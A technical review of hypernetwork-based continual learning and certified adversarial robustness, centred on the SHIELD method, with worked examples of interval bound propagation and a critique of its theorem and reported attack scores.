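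The results on photographs were mixed. With ResNet-32 as the target network, accuracy was about 82%, with virtually no forgetting. With the shallow network, accuracy fell by 3.5 points and ended below the 73.85% achieved by SI, a weight-penalty method. The ResNet-32 version also stored each task's batch normalisation statistics, which the network uses to rescale its internal values, so the hypernetwork alone did not preserve everything.

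The penalty is essential. With β set to zero, the hypernetwork's accuracy on old shuffled-digit tasks quickly fell to chance, while an ordinary network trained in sequence declined gradually. Forcing task information through the embedding is therefore not sufficient to avoid forgetting, though it may be necessary. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) attributes the success of hypernetworks to this constraint.

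### Intervals of weights

HNET's penalty discourages changes to old weights but sets no limit on the resulting loss of accuracy. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk et al., 2022) sets such a limit in a single network without a hypernetwork. Its method, InterContiNet, learns a range for each weight instead of one value. The ranges form a box of possible networks, and the box for each new task must lie inside the previous one. If every network in the first box classifies an image correctly, so will every network the method can reach later.

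Training on a task has two phases. The first adjusts the centres of the ranges to fit the new task, within the old box. The second fixes the centres, expands the ranges as far as the old box allows, and then narrows them until the worst network in the box reaches a user-chosen accuracy on the training images. In one experiment, the centre of the box reached 95.3% accuracy on the first task, and requiring the worst network to keep 95% of that would guarantee about 90.5% for the rest of training. The guarantee covers only the training images, and narrower ranges leave less room for later tasks.

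It also doesn't cover attacks, as the two-weight classifier shows. Suppose the first weight can range from 0.8 to 1.2 and the second from −4 to 4. The old input $(1,0)$ then scores between 0.8 and 1.2, so every network within these ranges classifies it correctly. But the ranges include the weights $(1,3)$, for which the robust margin is −0.2. Narrowing the second weight's range would not improve the worst clean score, because the second input value is zero. Wołczyk and colleagues point out that earlier work applied interval arithmetic to inputs to resist attacks, while theirs applies it to weights.

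InterContiNet is hard to train because it must manage a range for every weight. *HINT* (Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues, 2024; earlier called HyperInterval) moves the ranges to the task embeddings, which contain far fewer numbers. The hypernetwork turns a box of embeddings into a box of target weights, and training lowers the loss of the worst network in that box. To prevent forgetting, HINT applies HNET's penalty at the lower corner, centre and upper corner of each old embedding box. If the task number is available at test time, applying it only at the centre is enough, which is HNET's original penalty.

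When the task number is unknown, HINT can make all the boxes overlap and use a point they share to generate a single network for all tasks. It keeps each coordinate of a box's centre within $\gamma/M$ of zero and extends the box by $\gamma/M$ on both sides, where $M$ is the number of coordinates and $\gamma$ is a chosen constant, so every box contains the zero vector. The shared network reached 79.29% accuracy on Split MNIST, where guessing gives 50%, but only about 15% on Split CIFAR-100.

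With the task number known, HINT did much better than InterContiNet:

| Benchmark | InterContiNet | HINT |
|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 98.93% | 99.75% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 72.64% | 90.91% |
| Split CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 42.0% | 79.23% |

HINT's target network used batch normalisation, which InterContiNet's could not, and this may explain some of the difference on photographs. In the paper's comparison on Permuted MNIST, HINT scored 97.78%, slightly above plain HNET's 97.57%. HINT's guarantee against forgetting holds only while the penalty keeps the old outputs stable.

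### Generating less than a whole network

In other methods, the hypernetwork generates only part of what a task needs. *HyperMask* (2023) generates masks that select part of a larger network for each task. *Partial Hypernetworks for Continual Learning* (2023) freezes the early layers and generates the later ones. *Prototype Augmented Hypernetworks for Continual Learning* (2025) generates only the final classification layer from learned summaries of the task's classes.

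Work from 2026 applies the idea to large pretrained models by generating low-rank updates, which are small corrections to a layer's existing weights. *HyLoVQA* (2026) generates new updates for each image and question in a system that answers questions about images. *CLASP* (Gromski, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypernetwork to teach an image generator up to 100 new subjects in sequence, with a penalty of the same form as HNET's. Forgetting was about 23 times lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

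CLASP makes each embedding perpendicular to all earlier ones. In the matrix example, this would remove the interference completely, because a step along $e_2$ would have no effect at $e_1$. A real hypernetwork has hidden layers that mix its inputs, and the benefit was small. Without perpendicular embeddings, the corrections for earlier subjects drifted 7% more over a sequence of 49. *Exploiting Task Relationships in Continual Learning via Transferability-Aware Task Embeddings* (2025) keeps the original penalty but guides the embeddings with measurements of how related the tasks are, so that new tasks can benefit from what the hypernetwork has already learned.

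### Why the penalty preserves robustness but cannot create it

HNET's loss doesn't account for an attacker. The task loss uses clean images, and the penalty compares old weights with new ones without testing how the network behaves with either. If training on the first task produces the weights $(1,3)$, with a robust margin of −0.2 on the input $(1,0)$, preserving them perfectly will keep the margin at −0.2. This may even help an attacker, because an old attack keeps working if the network never changes.

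The same property protects a robust network. Let $\theta_j$ be the weights for task $j$ just after training. If the hypernetwork still produces exactly $\theta_j$ at the end of the sequence, then

$$f\big(x+\delta;\,H(e_j;\Phi_{\text{final}})\big)=f(x+\delta;\,\theta_j)\qquad\text{for every image } x \text{ and every change } \delta .$$

Robust accuracy is then unchanged under any attack at any radius, apart from randomness in the attack, and certified accuracy is unchanged too, as with a frozen network for each task. This guarantee is stronger than that of GPM or DGP, which protect the network's behaviour only at or very near old images. It requires the correct task number and a target network with no other changing parts. If a method generates only the last layer while the layers below keep learning, reproducing the last layer exactly is not enough.

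HNET also penalizes changes that the other methods allow. In the two-weight classifier, EWC and GPM would both let the old weights move from $(1,0)$ to $(1,3)$, but this move adds 9 to HNET's penalty. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that a future version could scale the penalty by each weight's importance, as EWC does. If that importance were measured on clean images, HNET would have the same weakness under attack as EWC.

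In practice the hypernetwork reproduces old weights only approximately, and errors that add little to the penalty can greatly reduce robustness. In the earlier example of 300 black background pixels, the small weight changes that made the robust margin negative would add only 0.03 to the penalty. Changing a single background weight by 0.17 would add about the same amount but lower the margin by only 0.05. So although HNET's near-perfect memory on clean images is encouraging, it does not prove that HNET would preserve robustness equally well.

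Making the networks robust in the first place requires a different task loss. SHIELD, by Krukowski and colleagues, keeps HNET's penalty unchanged but trains each generated network to classify every input in the allowed box correctly.

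## SHIELD: training the generated networks with guaranteed bounds

Adversarial training uses the worst image an attack finds, but the attack tries only some of the images in the allowed box and may miss the worst one. Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes the whole box through the network at once and computes a lower and an upper bound for each logit that hold for every image in the box. If the lower bound for the correct class is above the upper bounds for all other classes, no change within the radius can alter the prediction.

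### Passing a box through a network

IBP describes a box by its centre μ and its radius r, with one entry in each for every value. In the form given in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ changes them as follows:

$$\mu \;\to\; W\mu+b,\qquad r \;\to\; |W|\,r .$$

Here $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The centre goes through the layer like an ordinary input. The output radius covers the worst case, in which every input moves in the direction that pushes the output the same way, so their contributions add up. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so IBP applies it to both ends of each range.

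An example network has two inputs, two hidden units and two logits. The input is (0.6, 0.2), the radius is 0.1, and the first class is correct.

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.6 | 0.1 | [0.5, 0.7] |
| $x_2$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | [0.1, 0.3] |
| $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ | 0.4 | 0.2 | [0.2, 0.6] |
| $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x_1+x_2)$ | 0.5 | 0.15 | [0.35, 0.65] |
| $z_1=h_1+h_2$ | 0.9 | 0.35 | [0.55, 1.25] |
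| $z_2=h_1-h_2$ | −0.1 | 0.35 | [−0.45, 0.25] |

The correct logit is at least 0.55 and the other is at most 0.25. The difference, 0.30, is the certified margin. It is positive, so IBP has proved that no attack at this radius can succeed on this input.

The network is more robust than this margin suggests. The difference between the logits is $(h_1+h_2)-(h_1-h_2)=2h_2$, and $h_2$ is never below 0.35, so the true worst-case gap is 0.70. IBP gives a smaller margin because it bounds each logit separately. It uses $h_1=0.2$ for the lowest value of $z_1$ and $h_1=0.6$ for the highest value of $z_2$, but no single image can produce both.

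IBP also treats the two hidden units as independent, although both depend on the same inputs. Over the input box, the possible pairs $(h_1,h_2)$ form a slanted parallelogram. IBP replaces it with the smallest upright rectangle around it, which has twice the area and contains pairs that no allowed image can produce, such as (0.2, 0.35). The next layer starts from the rectangle, so the excess tends to grow with depth, which is called the wrapping effect.

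Part of the looseness is easy to avoid. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes the goal of IBP as a lower bound on the difference between the correct logit and each of the others. In the example, that difference is $2h_2$, and applying the rule for centres and radii directly to it gives exactly 0.70. SHIELD's definition of a certificate compares separate bounds for each logit, so it may reject images that bounding the difference directly would certify.

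The looseness matters more as the box grows. In the example, the certified margin is $1-7\varepsilon$ for small radii, while the true gap is $1-3\varepsilon$. IBP stops certifying the input at a radius of about 0.14, although no attack can succeed below about 0.33. Above 0.2, the range of $x_1-x_2$ includes zero, so the first hidden unit is active for some images in the box and inactive for others. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* calls such a unit unstable. For an unstable unit, IBP keeps only the lowest and highest outputs and discards how the output depends on the input. The convex hull relaxation, a tighter method, keeps some of that dependence.

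The bounds depend on the weights, so training can tighten them as well as raise the margin. This is why IBP works much better on networks trained with it than on others. For instance, a hidden unit that outputs zero over the whole box adds no width to the next layer. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) compared certified training methods in *CTBENCH* and found that certified networks have fewer active units.

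Krukowski and colleagues also needed interval versions of the other layers in their image classifiers. Average pooling averages the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately. They preferred average pooling to max pooling on Split CIFAR-100 because it makes training with IBP more stable. Batch normalisation computes its mean and variance from the lower and upper bounds together, then rescales both. If the learned scale is negative, the two bounds swap places.

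### The worst-case loss and its schedule

Training needs a single loss that captures the whole box. SHIELD uses the most pessimistic combination of the bounds, the lower bound $\underline z_y$ for the correct class $y$ and the upper bound $\bar z_k$ for every other class:

$$\hat z_k=\begin{cases}\underline z_k & \text{if } k=y,\\ \bar z_k & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

It then computes the ordinary cross-entropy loss on these logits. In the example, the clean logits (0.9, −0.1) give the correct class a probability of 73%, for a loss of 0.31. The pessimistic logits (0.55, 0.25) give it 57%, for a loss of 0.55. The worst image actually in the box, (0.5, 0.1), has a loss of 0.40.

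PGD can therefore find a loss of at most 0.40 here, and a weak attack would find a lower one. Adversarial training minimises the loss that an attack finds, which can be below the worst loss, while IBP minimises an upper bound on the worst loss. Lowering that bound limits the loss under every attack at that radius, and training does not have to run any attacks. However, the bound also covers combinations of activations that no image within the radius can produce, and training the network to handle them can reduce clean accuracy.

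SHIELD therefore mixes the worst-case loss with the ordinary one:

$$L_{\text{IBP}}=\kappa\,\mathrm{CE}(z,y)+(1-\kappa)\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat z,y),$$

where CE is cross-entropy, $z$ contains the clean logits, and κ is between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, the loss in the example is 0.43.

Wide boxes can destabilise the early stages of training, so SHIELD starts each task with κ = 1 and a radius of zero, which is ordinary training. The radius then grows in a straight line and reaches its target halfway through the task. If $E$ is the number of iterations, the schedules at iteration $i$ are

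$$\varepsilon_i=\min\!\Big(\frac{2i}{E},\,1\Big)\,\varepsilon,\qquad \kappa_i=\max\!\Big(\frac12,\;1-\frac{i}{2E}\Big).$$

On the digit sequences, with 5,000 iterations per task and a target radius of 0.01, the radius reaches 0.005 after 1,250 iterations and stays at 0.01 from iteration 2,500 onwards.

The supplement by Krukowski and colleagues contains three conflicting schedules for κ, the weight of the ordinary loss in the total. In the text, κ falls to 0.5 by the midpoint of training and stays there. In the formula, κ is 0.75 at the midpoint and reaches 0.5 only at the end. The pseudocode uses the same formula but stops updating κ halfway, which would leave it at 0.75. They report choosing κ = 0.5 for the main experiments, so the text is probably closest to what they intended.

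The complete loss adds the hypernetwork penalty $L_{\text{out}}$, which discourages changes to the weights generated for old tasks:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{IBP}}+\beta\,L_{\text{out}} .$$

Krukowski and colleagues set β to 0.001 on the digit sequences and 0.01 on Split CIFAR-100 and Split miniImageNet. In a separate test of β values, 0.01 and 1.0 worked best, and 0.001 led to considerable forgetting, particularly of the fifth and sixth tasks.

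### Interval MixUp

The second version of SHIELD uses Interval MixUp, which extends MixUp, the blending of pairs of images and their labels, to boxes. It picks both images from the current batch, so it needs no old data, and centres a box on the blend $\tilde x=\lambda x_a+(1-\lambda)x_b$ with radius

$$\varepsilon'=|2\lambda-1|\,\varepsilon .$$

With λ = 0.8 and ε = 0.005, the radius is 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.003. An equal blend has a radius of zero, so the network trains only on that point. Krukowski and colleagues argue that robustness around an image halfway between a cat and a ship has little value and that a large box there makes training harder. TABA, by Bai and colleagues, does the opposite and attacks near-equal blends at the full radius.

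Interval MixUp also treats labels differently from ordinary MixUp. In the worst-case part, each of the two labels has its own pessimistic logits:

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\hat z^{(a)},y_a\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\hat z^{(b)},y_b\big).$$

Here $\hat z^{(a)}$ is computed with $y_a$ as the correct class and $\hat z^{(b)}$ with $y_b$. Suppose a blend with λ = 0.8 produces the logit ranges from the earlier example. The loss for the first class uses the logits (0.55, 0.25) and is 0.55. The loss for the second uses (1.25, −0.45) and is 1.87. The mixed loss is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 1.87, or about 0.82.

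Krukowski and colleagues present mixing the losses as a departure from ordinary MixUp, which mixes the labels. Both methods give the same clean loss, because cross-entropy is linear in the label. The choice matters only for the worst-case loss, where a blended label would not determine which bounds to use. The mixed loss also cannot certify both labels, since a network cannot give two different answers for the same image. Certificates come later, from running IBP on real images at the full radius.

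Most blends are close to a real image because SHIELD draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which puts most values near 0 or 1 when α is small. With α = 0.1, the setting for the digit sequences, about 64% of blends give one image at least 99% of the weight, and the average box radius is 88% of the full radius. With α = 0.3, the setting for Split CIFAR-100, these figures are about 28% and 73%.

Interval MixUp raised clean accuracy from 93.58% to 97.96% on Permuted MNIST and from 64.24% to 67.45% on Split CIFAR-100. Krukowski and colleagues attribute its benefits partly to smaller boxes, which reduce the wrapping effect, and partly to smoother boundaries between classes. Their main comparison does not separate these two explanations, because the version without blends also trains on full-sized boxes. Plain IBP with a 27% smaller radius on Split CIFAR-100 would be a useful control.

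They also tried other rules for shrinking the box. On Permuted MNIST, the choice made almost no difference. On Split miniImageNet, the linear rule above reached 64.72% clean accuracy, compared with 60.2% for a cosine rule, 59.84% for a logarithmic one and 55.2% for a quadratic one. On Split CIFAR-100, the quadratic rule did slightly better than the linear one, at 67.6% against 66.97%. Each figure comes from one run, with other settings tuned for the linear rule, so the results are weak evidence that the linear rule is best.

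### When a certificate survives later training

Krukowski and colleagues call SHIELD the first certifiably robust continual learning method. IBP can certify each network just after it has learned its task, but the certificate applies only to the exact weights used to compute it. The network generated for an old task may change as the hypernetwork continues to learn.

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* already offered a guarantee against forgetting, but only on unaltered images. The November 2025 preprint of Krukowski and colleagues extended the idea to attacks by assuming that the optimisation preserves old networks. It did not establish how much an old network can change before its certificates fail. The 2026 version replaces the assumption with a condition on the size of the change.

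Let $\theta$ be an old task's weights when it was certified, and let $\theta+h$ be the weights the hypernetwork generates for the same task later. The certified margin for an image $x$ with label $y$ is

$$M(\theta)=\underline z_y(\theta)-\max_{j\ne y}\bar z_j(\theta).$$

Suppose that none of the bounds moves by more than Δ. In the worst case, the lower bound for the correct class falls by Δ and the highest competing upper bound rises by Δ:

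$$\underline z_y(\theta+h)\ge \underline z_y(\theta)-\Delta,\qquad \bar z_j(\theta+h)\le \bar z_j(\theta)+\Delta .$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$M(\theta+h)\ge M(\theta)-2\Delta .$$

The certificate therefore still holds if $M(\theta)>2\Delta$. In the worked example, the margin is 0.30, so the certificate holds for any Δ below 0.15. With Δ = 0.14, the lower bound for the correct class could fall from 0.55 to 0.41 and the competing upper bound could rise from 0.25 to 0.39, leaving a margin of 0.02.

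This argument is correct, but it is not quite the theorem that Krukowski and colleagues state. They define Δ as the largest change in any logit at the clean image:

$$\Delta=\big\|f(x;\theta+h)-f(x;\theta)\big\|_\infty .$$

The proof then uses Δ as a limit on how far the bounds can move. That step doesn't follow, because the bounds depend on every image in the box and Δ measures only the one at the centre.

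The two-weight classifier from earlier is a counterexample to the theorem, if its score is the first logit and the second logit is always zero. When its weights changed from (1, 0) to (1, 3), the clean score stayed the same, so Δ is zero and the theorem implies that the certificate still holds. But the margin at a radius of 0.3 fell from 0.7 to −0.2.

The theorem needs a different Δ, the largest logit change over the whole box:

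$$\Delta_{\text{box}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|f(x+\delta;\theta+h)-f(x+\delta;\theta)\big\|_\infty .$$

If $M(\theta)>2\Delta_{\text{box}}$, the correct logit stays above the others for every image in the box, so no attack within the box can succeed. In the two-weight classifier, the score changes by 0.9 at the attacked input (0.7, −0.3), more than the 0.35 the margin allows, and the corrected condition rightly gives no guarantee.

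Even then, IBP might not certify the new weights. An update can add two large contributions that cancel for every real image, but IBP treats them as independent, so the bounds loosen even though the function doesn't change. To guarantee that a new IBP calculation would succeed, Δ has to limit how far the bounds move, as in the derivation above.

The error matters less at small radii, but it can add up over the many values in an image. If the radius in the two-weight example were 0.01 instead of 0.3, the same change of weights would lower the margin only from 0.99 to 0.96. But if a linear classifier's weights for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image each changed by 0.05, the worst score at a radius of 0.005 could fall by as much as 0.77 while the clean score stayed the same.

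### What the survival rates measure

Enforcing the condition for every image during training would take too much computation, and it would be impossible without keeping old images. Krukowski and colleagues rely on the hypernetwork penalty instead. They argue that limiting the change in the generated weights also limits the change in the logits. This is reasonable for small changes, but they don't derive a value of β that would suffice, so the penalty makes certificates more likely to survive but doesn't guarantee it.

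They then checked how often the condition held after the last task. The table shows the percentage of images that met it, averaged over the first nine tasks and five runs.

| Benchmark | Average | Lowest task | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 97.70% | 96.83% | 98.73% |
| Rotated MNIST | 95.63% | 91.95% | 98.34% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 99.00% | 95.21% | 100.00% |

These rates appear to count only images that had a certificate when the network learned their task, which the supplement describes as "initially robust" samples. The rates cannot be shares of all test images, because a misclassified image cannot have a certificate. SHIELD misclassifies about a third of the clean test images in Split CIFAR-100, yet three of that benchmark's tasks have a rate of 100%.

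A survival rate of 99% is therefore compatible with almost any certified accuracy. At that rate, a network that certifies 60 of 100 test images after learning a task ends with a certified accuracy of 59.4%, while one that certifies only 10 ends with 9.9%. Robust backward transfer has the same weakness.

The check also uses the change at the clean image. It shows that the logits of old images moved very little compared with their certified margins, which is good evidence that the hypernetwork still reproduces its old networks well. It does not show that 99% of the certificates survived, because Δ is measured only at the clean image and the true rates could be higher or lower. If Δ covered the whole box, the rates would be cautious estimates, since a network can fail the condition and still be robust.

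Krukowski and colleagues also plot the logit change against half the certified margin for Permuted MNIST and Split CIFAR-100. For most images, the change is far below this limit. But they define the margin in the plot using the weights from after the last task, while the theorem requires the weights from before the change. This may be only a slip in the notation. If the plot does use the final weights, it could not show an image that had lost its certificate, because the image's margin would be negative and the scale is logarithmic.

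The simplest test would be to rerun IBP on the old test images with the final weights and count how many of the original certificates still hold. This requires no theorem and, like the published check, needs the old images.

Combining intervals for weights with intervals for inputs could give a real guarantee without old images. Suppose the weights of the two-weight classifier are (1, 0) after the first task and each may move by up to 0.1 later. The first input is between 0.7 and 1.3 and its weight is at least 0.9, so their product is at least 0.63. The product of the second input and its weight is at least −0.03. The score is therefore at least 0.60 for all allowed inputs and weights. After later training, checking that neither weight has moved by more than 0.1 would be enough to know that the certificate still holds.

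This calculation would be hard to scale to SHIELD's classifiers. If the input also had 300 black background pixels, each with a weight of zero, the weights could move by less than 0.008 before the calculation stopped giving a positive score at the same radius. SHIELD's classifiers have far more weights, and the bounds would loosen at each of their several layers. The hypernetwork would also need a strict limit on how far each generated weight can move, and its penalty does not provide one.

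The hypernetwork still seems important in practice. When Krukowski and colleagues replaced it with EWC but kept IBP and Interval MixUp, clean accuracy fell from 97.96% to 58.77% on Permuted MNIST and from 67.45% to 15.97% on Split CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 10%. Networks that misclassify so many clean images cannot have many correct predictions to certify. The comparison probably exaggerates the hypernetwork's contribution, since Ru and colleagues reached 84.9% on Permuted MNIST with EWC and a different defence. EWC may combine badly with IBP, or it may have needed more tuning.

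### Certified accuracy and the size of the box

Krukowski and colleagues do use IBP to measure certified accuracy, which they call verified accuracy. This measure includes images that never had a certificate and uses the bounds of the final network, so it avoids both problems with the survival rates. They plot it for four benchmarks, using the best models from a single random seed, but give no table of values. They say Interval MixUp raises verified accuracy well above that of plain IBP and brings it close to clean accuracy.

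How impressive this is depends on the radius. In the main experiments, SHIELD trained with smaller boxes than the ones it later faced under attack on most benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Training radius | The same in 255ths | AutoAttack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted and Rotated MNIST | 0.01 | 2.55/255 | 20/255 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 1.28/255 | 2/255 |
| Split miniImageNet | 2/255 | 2/255 | 2/255 |
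| TinyImageNet | 0.005 | 1.28/255 | 2/255 |

On the digits, the AutoAttack radius (20/255) is nearly eight times the training radius (0.01), so the certificates do not cover the attack and cannot confirm the robust accuracy. The same is true of Split CIFAR-100, though the gap between the radii is much smaller. The two radii match only on Split miniImageNet.

Krukowski and colleagues also plot certified accuracy on Permuted MNIST over a range of radii, which is more informative than a single value because the reader can choose the radius that matters. But as the two-logit example shows, IBP can fail to certify an input long before an attack can succeed, and this gap widens as the radius grows. Low certified accuracy at 20/255 would therefore not mean that the network is vulnerable at that radius.

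Krukowski and colleagues also tried radii of 20/255 and 25/255 in their hyperparameter search on the digit datasets, but chose 0.01 for its validation performance. In a separate experiment with smaller networks and no Interval MixUp, they trained at 25/255, which is larger than the AutoAttack radius. Clean accuracy was 90.71% on Permuted MNIST and 93.12% on Rotated MNIST, compared with 93.58% and 95.62% for the plain version in the main experiments. Because the networks were also smaller, the larger radius may account for only part of the difference. Certificates at this radius would cover the AutoAttack tests, so this setting is more useful for judging the claim of certified robustness.

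Research on certified training for a single dataset commonly uses radii of 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. SHIELD trains with smaller radii. It uses 0.01 on the digits, which is a tenth of the smaller MNIST radius and a thirtieth of the larger, and 0.005 on Split CIFAR-100, which is about two thirds of the smaller CIFAR-10 radius and a sixth of the larger. The certified digit network in Croce and Hein's survey kept its accuracy above 93% at 0.3, though it learned all ten digits at once and did not have to retain earlier tasks.

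Methods for non-sequential training have continued to improve on plain IBP. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* describes IBP as the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for certified training. Both this paper and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) use a teacher network that resists attacks in tests to help train a certifiably robust network. This approach could suit SHIELD, because a separate teacher for the current task would need no data from earlier tasks.

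Comparing these methods is difficult even without a task sequence. Mao and colleagues found that earlier papers used different training schedules and certification methods, and systematically tuned their settings too little. They compared the methods again under equal conditions and concluded that reducing the regularisation in the right way is crucial, especially at large radii. SHIELD's mixed loss and shrinking boxes do something similar by easing the constraint that IBP places on the network. It is unclear whether they would be enough at the usual radii.

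In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson certify robustness without interval bounds. They design a network whose output can never move further than its input, so the gap between its logits gives a distance within which its answer cannot change. This approach had been hard to scale, but they extended it to networks with billions of parameters. Their orthogonal layers preserve Euclidean distance, which combines the changes to all pixels into one length, whereas SHIELD limits the change to each pixel separately. If an attacker changes every value of a CIFAR image by 8/255, the Euclidean distance is about 1.74, so a certificate for a distance of 0.5 would not cover that attack. Certified accuracies for the two kinds of radius are therefore not directly comparable.

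## What the reported attack scores show

In the main experiments, SHIELD's certificates cover the AutoAttack radius on only one benchmark, so most of the evidence that it resists these attacks comes from running them. Krukowski and colleagues compare SHIELD's robust accuracy with that of DGP, the gradient-projection method, when the model is given the task each image belongs to. The table gives average accuracy in percent after the last task.

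| Benchmark | Method | AutoAttack | PGD | FGSM | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | DGP | 81.6 | 81.2 | 75.8 | 97.6 |
| | SHIELD, plain | 80.91 | 90.11 | 78.87 | 93.58 |
| | SHIELD, Interval MixUp | 80.08 | 97.44 | 79.09 | 97.96 |
| Rotated MNIST | DGP | 81.6 | 82.6 | 78.6 | 98.1 |
| | SHIELD, plain | 85.64 | 92.94 | 83.82 | 95.62 |
| | SHIELD, Interval MixUp | 82.91 | 97.88 | 83.03 | 98.32 |
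| Split CIFAR-100 | DGP | 36.6 | 39.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 |
| | SHIELD, plain | 60.91 | 59.77 | 45.37 | 64.24 |
| | SHIELD, Interval MixUp | 63.08 | 62.39 | 46.48 | 67.45 |
| Split miniImageNet | DGP | 32.1 | 33.8 | 35.5 | 44.8 |
| | SHIELD, plain | 56.22 | 56.8 | 53.08 | 59.52 |
| | SHIELD, Interval MixUp | 57.9 | 58.47 | 54.1 | 62.67 |

SHIELD's AutoAttack scores are averages over two training runs. Its other scores are averages over five runs, or three on Split miniImageNet. DGP's scores are averages over five runs. Krukowski and colleagues copied DGP's scores from Ru and colleagues, reading the Split miniImageNet ones off a graph.

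### The case for SHIELD

On photographs, SHIELD with Interval MixUp has an AutoAttack accuracy 26.5 points higher than DGP's on Split CIFAR-100 and 25.8 points higher on Split miniImageNet. Under attack on Split CIFAR-100, it keeps 94% of its clean accuracy, compared with 54% for DGP.

On the digits, the two methods score about the same under AutoAttack. DGP is 1.5 points ahead on Permuted MNIST, and SHIELD is 1.3 points ahead on Rotated MNIST. Interval MixUp consistently improves AutoAttack accuracy only on the photographs, although Krukowski and colleagues write that it consistently improves accuracy on both clean and attacked images. On Rotated MNIST, it raised clean accuracy by 2.7 points and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by the same amount.

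SHIELD scores higher under attack on the digits when it trains with larger boxes. In the separate experiment with smaller networks, a training radius of 25/255 and no Interval MixUp, it reached 88.43% under AutoAttack on Permuted MNIST and 90.36% on Rotated MNIST. Those scores are 7 and 9 points above DGP's, though clean accuracy is 7 and 5 points lower. On Split CIFAR-100, a small version trained at a radius of 2/255 scored 54.55% under AutoAttack and 59.36% on clean images. Its AutoAttack score is lower than the main version's but 18 points above DGP's.

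Krukowski and colleagues also argue that SHIELD needs its hypernetwork. They report no attack scores for the version that uses EWC instead, but that version classified only 15.97% of clean images correctly on Split CIFAR-100, so its robust accuracy could hardly be high.

### How large the attacks were

The columns of the table can't be read as one network facing stronger and stronger attacks, because the radius changes from column to column. It is also unclear what radius PGD had. Ru and colleagues list two values for it, ξ and δ, and define neither. On the digits, ξ is 2/255 and δ is 40/255. The natural reading is a step of 2/255 in a box of radius 40/255, since PGD normally takes small steps. But they also use ξ for FGSM, where the only possible meaning is the radius. Krukowski and colleagues, who say they used the same attack settings, call δ the step size in their experiment on TinyImageNet.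 The two readings give very different attacks:

| Benchmark | AutoAttack radius | FGSM radius | PGD, if δ is the radius | PGD, if δ is the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted and Rotated MNIST | 20/255 | 25/255 | Radius 40/255, steps of 2/255 | Radius 2/255, steps of 40/255 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Radius 4/255, steps of 1/255 | Radius 1/255, steps of 4/255 |
| Split miniImageNet | 2/255 | 2/255 | Radius 4/255, steps of 1/255 | Radius 1/255, steps of 4/255 |

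SHIELD's scores on the digits fit the last column. On Permuted MNIST, a single FGSM step of 25/255 lowered its accuracy from 97.96% to 79.09%, while 100 steps of PGD lowered it only to 97.44%. A box of radius 40/255 contains every image that FGSM produced, so 100 steps of PGD inside it should lower accuracy more than FGSM did. The half-point loss under PGD is about what one would expect at a radius of 2/255.

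DGP's scores fit the other reading. It scores 81.2% under PGD and 81.6% under AutoAttack at 20/255, and ten PGD steps of 2/255 would add up to 20/255. If PGD's radius were only 2/255, it should have lowered the score far less than AutoAttack did.

The two papers therefore probably ran PGD on the digits with very different radii. If so, one method faced a mild attack and the other a much stronger one, and SHIELD's 16-point lead over DGP under PGD on Permuted MNIST is weak evidence about which method is more robust.

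Steps larger than the radius cause another problem. On TinyImageNet, Krukowski and colleagues used a radius of 2/255 and a step of 4/255. A pixel with brightness 100 can then take any value from 98 to 102, and each step moves it by 4. A step up takes it from 98 to 102, or from 100 to 104, which the projection cuts back to 102. After the first step, every pixel with a nonzero gradient is at one end of its range.

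Suppose the loss is highest when this pixel is at 101. At 102 the gradient points down, so the pixel jumps to 98, where the gradient points up and the pixel jumps back to 102. The attack can repeat this for all 100 steps without trying 101. AutoAttack's version of PGD also starts with steps of twice the radius, but halves them when progress stalls.

This may not matter much for a network whose loss is nearly linear inside the box, because the worst image is then at a corner. But it weakens one of the checks in the supplement. Krukowski and colleagues ran PGD with up to 200 steps and found that accuracy fell early and then levelled off, which they take as evidence that SHIELD resists longer attacks. Accuracy can also level off because an attack that jumps between corners has stopped finding new images. Running PGD with smaller steps would show which explanation is right.

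### Signs of a weak attack

Many early defences only looked robust because gradient attacks could not find a useful direction. A weak attack often shows up as scores in an impossible or unlikely order:

- Accuracy under attack should not exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged.
- A larger radius should not raise accuracy, because the larger box contains the smaller one.
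- Many steps should do at least as much damage as one step at the same radius.
- AutoAttack should do at least about as much damage as PGD at the same radius, because it includes an improved version of PGD.
- At a very large radius, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing or below. With a radius of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

Attacks search for adversarial examples and can miss them, so small violations may mean little. A violation of several points usually means that an attack failed or that the settings were not as stated.

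Krukowski and colleagues attacked HNET, an undefended hypernetwork, on Permuted MNIST in the class-incremental setting, where it had to identify the task itself. It scored 93.97% on clean images, 89.16% under PGD, 12.02% under FGSM and 3.96% under AutoAttack.

If all three attacks had similar radii, this would be a clear failure of PGD, since one gradient step did far more damage than a hundred. The gradients were usable, because FGSM relies on them too. The simplest explanation for the scores is a PGD radius of 2/255. In either case, 89.16% under this attack is not evidence of robustness. An undefended network scored higher under this PGD than DGP did under Ru and colleagues' PGD.

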